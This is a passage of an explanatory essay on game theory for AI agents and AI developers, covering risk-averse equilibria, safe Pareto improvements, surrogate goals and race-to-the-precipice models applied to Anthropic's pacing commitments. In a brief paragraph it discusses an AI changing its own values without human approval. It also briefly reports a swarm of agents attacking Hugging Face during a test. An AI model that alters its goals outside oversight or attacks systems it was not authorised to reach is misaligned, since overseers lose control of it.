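An agent can also build its dislike of risk into the payoffs. In *A Game-Theoretic Framework for Managing Risk in Multi-Agent Systems*, Slumbers, Mguni and colleagues (2022) score each strategy by its average payoff minus γ times its variance, where a larger γ means more caution. The variance measures how much the payoff varies around its average because of what the other agents might do. In a risk-averse equilibrium, each agent's strategy scores best against the others' strategies, and every agent takes each available action with at least a small probability.

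In their example, two cars are on opposite sides of a road, each stuck behind a tractor. A driver who stays in lane gets 5 if the other also stays and 0 if the other overtakes. A driver who overtakes gets 20 if the other stays, but −50 if both overtake. If the other driver stays with 99% probability, overtaking is worth 19.3 on average and staying 4.95. The variance is about 48.5 for overtaking and 0.25 for staying, so staying scores better once γ is above about 0.3.

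In a driving simulation of this kind, cars trained with the method crashed an average of 5.5 times per 50 test runs, compared with 38.5 for the best alternative. They waited for the oncoming traffic to pass before overtaking. Their average reward was also higher, so in this case the extra safety did not reduce performance.

The results in a Stag Hunt on a grid were less favourable. Pairs of agents trained with the method caught 0.48 stags on average, while pairs trained with the alternatives caught between about 26 and 29. The cautious agents gathered plants instead. Even so, the stag gored them 5.65 times on average, more often than it gored agents trained with four of the five alternatives. The method did protect them when they met agents that insisted on hunting the stag, because the stag caught those agents instead.

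Penalising variance can make an agent turn down a better option. A coin flip that pays 5 or 15 is never worse than a certain payoff of 5, but its variance is 25. With γ at 0.3, the coin flip scores 10 − 7.5 = 2.5, so the agent takes the certain 5. Slumbers and colleagues acknowledge that penalising only outcomes below the average would be better.

In an assurance game, this kind of caution can also cause the outcome that both sides fear. Suppose each of the two neighbouring states is 90% sure that the other will hold back. Holding back is then worth 3.6 on average, with a variance of 1.44. With γ at 0.5, its score is 2.88, which is less than the 3 from mobilising, so both states mobilise.

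### Making a failed negotiation less costly

Two sides that can't agree on what is fair may still be able to agree on how to limit the damage when their claims clash. Of the two AIs that share 100 hours on a computer, the first claims 50 hours and the second claims 66⅔. Suppose that when their claims clash, each blocks the other and neither gets any time. They could keep their claims but agree in advance that, in a clash, each gets only the hours the other hasn't claimed. The first would then get 33⅓ hours and the second 50, and 16⅔ hours would go unused.

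Neither side has to accept the other's idea of fairness, and each ends up with as much as if it had given in. This is a safe Pareto improvement, a change to how agents bargain that leaves all of them at least as well off whatever their original strategies were. DiGiovanni, in *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (2026), considers such changes unusually robust for this reason. The agenda sets out the plans of the Center on Long-Term Risk, which studies how to prevent catastrophic conflict between AIs.

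The arrangement for the computer is a form of renegotiation. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) describes programs that follow their original strategy unless it leads to a wasteful outcome, in which case they switch to a better one. In the agenda's version, a program accepts an improvement only if both sides propose the same one. That can fail too, because each side may prefer a different improvement. For example, the AIs could disagree over who gets the unused hours.

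A surrogate goal makes threats less harmful. Suppose a blackmailer threatens to cause a blackout unless the AI that runs a power grid pays him. The AI's developers could give it a second goal, protecting a worthless file, and make it exactly as willing to pay to save the file as to prevent a blackout. If deleting the file is easier for the blackmailer than causing a blackout, he has reason to threaten the file instead. If the AI then refuses to pay and he deletes the file, nobody loses power.

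The AI has to give in to threats against the file about as readily as it would to threats of a blackout. If it gives in less readily, the blackmailer will go back to threatening a blackout, and if it gives in more readily, it becomes easier to exploit. The blackmailer also has to believe that the AI really has the new goal. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) studies safe Pareto improvements that use commitments others can verify afterwards, which may be easier to arrange than proof in advance.

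Making conflict less harmful can encourage agents to demand more. Once the AIs have agreed on their fallback, the second can raise its claim from 66⅔ hours to 80 at no risk. The second gets 80 hours if the first gives in and 50 if the first doesn't. The first would get 20 hours either way, so it has a reason to refuse the agreement. DiGiovanni expects agents to join only if joining doesn't encourage higher demands, and says it is still an open question how they would define or check that condition.

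DiGiovanni also worries that developers could rule out these arrangements by accident. A strict ban on an AI changing its own values without human approval would block a surrogate goal if no human were available to approve it. The ban has a good purpose, however, since an AI allowed to change its values in an emergency might misjudge what counts as one. He suggests a narrow exception for surrogate goals when the AI can't reach any human.

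### Withdrawing reliance without punishing accidents

An agent should decide in advance what would make it stop relying on a counterpart, since it may judge badly during a crisis. If it stops for good after the first press, it can lose a careful counterpart over a single accident. At the rates used earlier, a cautious counterpart presses in 2% of rounds and a reckless one in 30%. The table compares stopping after the first press with two rules that count presses in separate blocks of ten rounds.

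| Stop relying after | Cautious counterparts dropped within 50 rounds | Reckless counterparts dropped within 10 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 press | 64% | 97% |
| 2 presses in a block | 8% | 85% |
| 3 presses in a block | 0.4% | 62% |

Waiting for a second press spares most cautious counterparts and still catches most reckless ones in the first block. The agent must survive the press it overlooks, and risk capital helps it do so. In the program by Roman and colleagues, an agent with plenty of capital is less likely to answer a single defection with its own. An agent with little capital can't safely be that patient, so it should lower the stakes before it tolerates any accidents.

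A counterpart that knows the rule can exploit it by pressing once in every block. Temporary withdrawal limits this because every press has a consequence, though none ends the relationship. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with R = 3, T = 4, P = 1 and S = 0, a counterpart gains 1 by pressing against an agent that holds back. If the agent then presses for one round, the counterpart gets at most 1 in that round instead of 3. This loss of at least 2 exceeds the gain, so a counterpart that cares about the next round has no reason to press on purpose. After an accidental press, both sides have one bad round and can then cooperate again.

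The counterpart has to know about this rule beforehand. Otherwise it may mistake the withdrawal for an attack and retaliate, and a single accident could start a long feud. If possible, the agent should also withdraw in a way that doesn't threaten the counterpart. For example, a state alarmed by troop movements across the border can man its fortifications without sending tanks forward.

The proper response in RSS is similar. The rear car brakes whenever the gap is too short, whether the driver in front braked out of malice or for a child in the road. Once the gap is safe again, the rear car doesn't keep extra distance to punish the other driver. If the same driver brakes hard repeatedly, the following driver can raise her estimate of m and stay further back.

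## A worked case: AI developers and their rivals

Anthropic is one of several companies racing to build AI systems more capable than people. Each must decide whether to slow down without knowing what the others will do. A common argument against slowing down alone is that a more reckless developer would then take the lead. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, includes a version of this argument, saying that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace".

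### Does a careful entrant reduce the risk?

Suppose a careful developer is deciding whether to enter a race against one rival. If it stays out, the rival has a 20% risk of causing a disaster. If it enters, each developer has a 50% chance of finishing first, and only the winner's system can cause a disaster. The careful developer's system would carry a 10% risk, but competition would make the rival hurry and raise its risk to 30%. The overall risk would be 0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 30% = 20%, the same as if the careful developer had stayed out.

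In general, if the entrant wins with probability w, entering reduces the total risk only if

w × (rival's risk in a race − entrant's risk) > rival's risk in a race − rival's risk alone.

The left side is the benefit of sometimes replacing the rival's system with a safer one, and the right side is the extra risk from the rival's haste. In the example, both are 10 percentage points. The table shows what could make one side larger than the other, with the rival's risk alone fixed at 20%.

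| Change | Total risk if the developer enters |
|---|---|
| None | 20% |
| The entrant wins 60% of the time | 18% |
| The entrant wins 60% of the time, and the rival takes more risks to catch up (35%) | 20% |
| The rival copies some of the entrant's safeguards (25%) | 17.5% |
| The entrant hurries too (15%) | 22.5% |
| Both sides finish their systems, and either can independently cause a disaster | 37% |

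A rival that falls behind may well take more risks. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants who were behind chose unsafe development more often, and participants also responded to their opponent's earlier choices. A careful developer that pulls ahead may therefore make its rival more dangerous. The experiment was a simplified game, so it can't show how large this effect would be between companies.

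The case for taking part is stronger if the others would hurry anyway. Suppose four developers are equally likely to win, and a win by any of the first three carries a 30% risk whatever the fourth does. If a win by the fourth carries a 10% risk, the total risk is 25% with it in the race and 30% without it. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites a 2020 count of 72 research programmes on artificial general intelligence in 37 countries, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns. Somebody would probably carry on if this developer slowed down, but few of those programmes are likely to be close to the lead. The case for taking part therefore depends on how much the leading rivals would slow down in response.

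A developer may also wrongly believe that it is the more careful one. Suppose two equally careful developers would each carry a 15% risk alone and a 25% risk in a race. Each believes that its own risk in a race would be only 10%, and that the other's would be 30% alone and 35% in a race. Each calculates that entering cuts the total risk from 30% to 22.5%, so both enter. The true risk is then 25%, but it would have been 15% if either had stayed out.

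A developer's confidence in its own caution is weak evidence that it is cautious, because its rival may be just as confident. A developer's record is a better guide. In July 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a test. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), warned against treating this as one company's failure, since similar but less severe incidents had happened across the industry, including at Anthropic.

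### How a race makes careful teams reckless

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published as a journal article in 2016) uses a model to show that a race can be dangerous even if no team is more reckless than the others.

1. Each of n teams has a capability, c, drawn at random between 0 and µ. A larger µ means that skill matters more than taking risks.
2. Each team chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety).
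3. The team with the highest c − s builds the first AI, so precautions cost a team some of its speed.
4. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.
5. A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster and 1 − e if another team's AI succeeds. The number e is the teams' enmity. If e is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster, and if e is 0, a team doesn't care who wins.

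In the first case, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. If one of two teams lowers its safety by a small amount, ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning instead of losing is worth se to it, so its expected gain is εse/µ. But it would have won half the time anyway, and in those cases its AI is now more likely to cause a disaster, so it loses ε/2 in expectation. The gain and the loss are equal when s = µ/(2e). With n teams, the safety level is µ/(en), capped at 1.

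Now suppose the two teams know that their capabilities are 1.6 and 1.4, and that e is 1. The weaker team can win by choosing a safety level more than 0.2 below the leader's. It will do so as long as its AI would have any chance of success, because a rival's success is worth nothing to it. The leader can prevent this only by cutting its safety to 0.2, so that the weaker team would need to give up all its precautions to win. The risk of disaster is then 80%. If µ is 2, the same teams would both have chosen complete safety had they known nothing about their capabilities.

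In general, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by e, up to a maximum of 1. In a third case, each team knows only its own capability, and weak teams take the most risks. The table gives the average risk of disaster, calculated from the model's formulas.

| Teams | e | µ | Nobody knows any capabilities | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
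| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

In this model, the risk is always lowest when teams know neither their own capabilities nor one another's, because a team that doesn't know how close the race is has less reason to cut its precautions. Once teams know their own capabilities, telling them about one another's can raise or lower the risk. It lowers the risk when enmity and µ are both low.

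The danger here comes from knowledge about capability, so inspectors have reason to be careful about publishing who is ahead and how they got there. The result is no argument against letting inspectors check a rival's precautions, because the teams already predict one another's safety correctly.

Reducing enmity lowers the risk in all three cases. Developers could reduce it with a windfall clause, a promise to share any enormous profits. Losing matters less when the winner shares. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) extends the model to include such a promise.

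Other models give reckless developers more to lose. In *To regulate or not* (2019), teams that ignore safety develop faster but may suffer a setback that wipes out their own gains and harms nobody else. Suppose two safe teams would share a prize, but an unsafe team would beat a safe one and take the whole prize unless it suffered a setback. If the prize is all that matters, a team then gains by ignoring safety only if the chance of a setback is below one half. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) adds the possibility that customers discover that a team is unsafe and reject its products. If setbacks and exposure are likely enough, a reckless rival may fall behind without anyone having to race it. But these penalties don't stop a team whose first serious accident is the disaster itself.

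### Which game are the developers playing?

Supporters of racing often describe it as a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which evidence about a rival's caution makes no difference to the choice. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes this description, arguing that racing increases several risks to the racer, that its benefits may be overestimated, and that it makes rivals more likely to race.

If a developer would rather slow down with its rivals than win a fast race, but would rather race than slow down alone, it is in an assurance game instead. It may still race because p is too low. If slowing down is worthwhile only when three rivals also slow down, and each independently does so with a probability of 80%, p is only 0.51.

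The pledges of 2026 could raise p, provided that a reckless developer would have found them harder to make.

### A pause that depends on rivals

Anthropic used to promise that it would pause development and deployment if it couldn't put the required safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability, as Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. It dropped that promise in February 2026. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, as saying that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

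The version of the policy that took effect in July 2026 contains two commitments to delay. They apply to "highly capable" models, meaning roughly those that could replace Anthropic's research staff or dramatically speed up AI progress.

- If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay as needed until it can argue strongly that it has contained catastrophic risk. This lasts only while it believes it has a significant lead.
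- If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models have contained the risk, it will delay as needed until its own safety measures are at least as good as theirs.

This commitment is conditional, and it doesn't cover the hardest case, in which a less careful rival is close behind. Anthropic then has neither a significant lead nor evidence that everyone is safe, so it hasn't promised to delay. It says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too, but it doesn't commit to doing so. Anthropic also decides for itself whether the conditions hold, although the policy provides for outside reviewers to examine its risk reports.

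The old promise was weaker than it looked. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a forum post by someone who had pushed for the change, points out that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had warned that it might if other developers didn't adopt similar commitments. Anthropic is more candid about this in the new version, but rivals who read it learn that they can prevent a pause by staying close behind Anthropic.

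### Statements and inspections

By late July 2026, more than a thousand employees of leading AI developers had signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". The blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, counted 1,224 signatures and noted that OpenAI and Anthropic had endorsed it. The letter, as quoted in AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, calls for government support for an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". It commits no company to slow down, but it shows that many people inside these companies want slowing down to be possible.

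In September Amodei went further and called on developers to slow the pace at which they improve their models. He gave two reasons. AI was increasingly helping to build its successors, and the attack on Hugging Face had shown what badly aligned agents could do. He thought that an extra year or two of research before models reached critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. He proposed three steps:

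1. developers give outside evaluators ongoing access like that of employees;
2. developers in democratic countries agree on common standards and limits on the pace;
3. governments seek a global agreement.

Anthropic committed itself only to the first step. Business Standard's *From AI race to AI brakes* reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same, while Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind expressed support for the essay. Altman's pledge is a promise to allow inspection, which will begin only when the evaluators start work.

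Amodei (2026) says in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, that Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators. An earlier review gives some idea of what such access can reveal. Anthropic let METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, examine internal data and interview staff. METR concluded in November that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

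That finding was awkward for a company whose chief executive was calling for a slowdown, so the review is more credible than another promise. But Anthropic redacted much of the report. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. He said the details were commercially sensitive and might show others how to go faster. Helping rivals speed up is the kind of danger Armstrong and colleagues' model describes. An embedded evaluator could report on a developer's precautions without publishing such details.

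OpenAI has suggested a measure that could be easier to share. According to thezvi's *AI #196*, OpenAI published how its models' perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, had improved over time. It called on others to do the same and proposed using the figures to measure the pace of development. For now this is a disclosure, and outsiders would need access to the models to check the figures.

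TecnoAndroid's *GPT-6 Sol e Luna* reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI released new models within days of one another, soon after the September appeals. This is weaker evidence of bad faith than it looks, because Amodei had said that pacing doesn't mean halting training or technical progress. Several of the new models also mainly offered lower prices, which doesn't necessarily advance the frontier.

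Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, raises a different objection. He thinks Anthropic is winning the race and doubts that the industry should regulate itself. A limit on everyone's pace could protect the leader's position, so even a leader that doesn't care about safety might support one. Rivals could then infer little about the leader's caution from its support.

### What governments added

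Amodei says that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, from September 2026, advocated steps similar to embedded evaluators across the industry. Because the accord is voluntary, signing it is a promise, and a reckless company that expected nobody to check could make that promise as easily as a careful one.

Donald Trump opposed a slowdown. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes him as saying that "whoever wins AI wins". It also quotes the Chinese newspaper *Global Times*, which described Amodei's proposal as an attempt to hold back China's AI development. Each country's suspicion could give the other a reason to hurry, as in the arms race between two frightened states.

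The United States and China have since taken steps towards a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. A hotline lets the two sides exchange statements, but it doesn't verify anything or limit what either side does. It could still keep one side from mistaking an accident for an attack, an error the models made in Payne's simulated nuclear crises.

### A six-week delay

Anthropic also announced on 30 November that it was postponing pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of building a model, by at least six weeks, from November to January. It wanted to improve the model's alignment and the security protecting its weights. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the passage from his second essay.

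If the delay shrinks Anthropic's lead, it is a costly signal. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) reports that the company also moved dozens of engineers from improving capabilities to safety, security and related work, and that more than 100 other employees will follow. Smaller-scale research continued, which will make up for some of the lost time.

Outsiders can't easily tell how much Anthropic gives up by delaying. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, points out that nobody outside the company saw the original schedule or can see when training starts. But Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in its October filing for its stock-market listing. Since a false statement there carries legal risk, even this critic believes something in the schedule changed. Anthropic's shares rose by about 7% on the day of the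 announcement, though index funds also had to buy them that day.

The delay also serves Anthropic's own interests, because better security protects its most valuable property from theft. A developer that cared only about profit might have delayed for that reason. Moving researchers to alignment work would be better evidence of caution, and embedded evaluators could confirm the move.

On the same day, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, issued a statement proposing flexible limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence. Amodei proposed legislation on testing, evaluators and the pace of development, because voluntary measures wouldn't bind every company. A law with penalties would lower T, the payoff from pressing ahead while others hold back, and would also apply to developers who had made no promises.

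### Slowing down alone

The argument against unilateral restraint is strongest when rivals are numerous, close and indifferent to what one developer does. Under those conditions, a careful developer that drops out makes it more likely that a careless one wins. Anthropic argues that dropping out would also mean losing the ability to do safety research. Amodei adds that a successful developer can start a "Race to the Top", because competitors adopt its safety practices to attract staff and customers. This matches the case in the first example where the rival copies safeguards and the total risk falls to 17.5%.

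Amodei admits that being ahead "also accelerates the field". The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, sees this as a reason to doubt the strategy, because Anthropic's progress encourages others to race and, by Amodei's own account, the company could set a good example from second place. If competitors copy Anthropic's speed as well as its safeguards, the risk from them may not fall at all.

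Restraint can be worthwhile even if a developer stays in the race. In the first example, suppose a short delay lowers the careful developer's chance of winning from 50% to 45%. If nothing else changes, the total risk rises from 20% to 21%. But the delay reduces the total if it cuts the developer's own risk from 10% to below about 7.8%, or if it makes the rival relax enough to lower its risk from 30% to below about 28.2%. A combination of smaller improvements in both could also be enough.

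A developer that stays in the race because it is careful has to remain careful, because if it hurries until its own risk matches its rivals', replacing one of their systems with its own gains nothing. A short delay lets it find out whether rivals will also slow down, while risking only part of its lead. If they speed up, it can resume, but it should first check whether the extra time has made its own system safer, since that benefit doesn't depend on what the others do.
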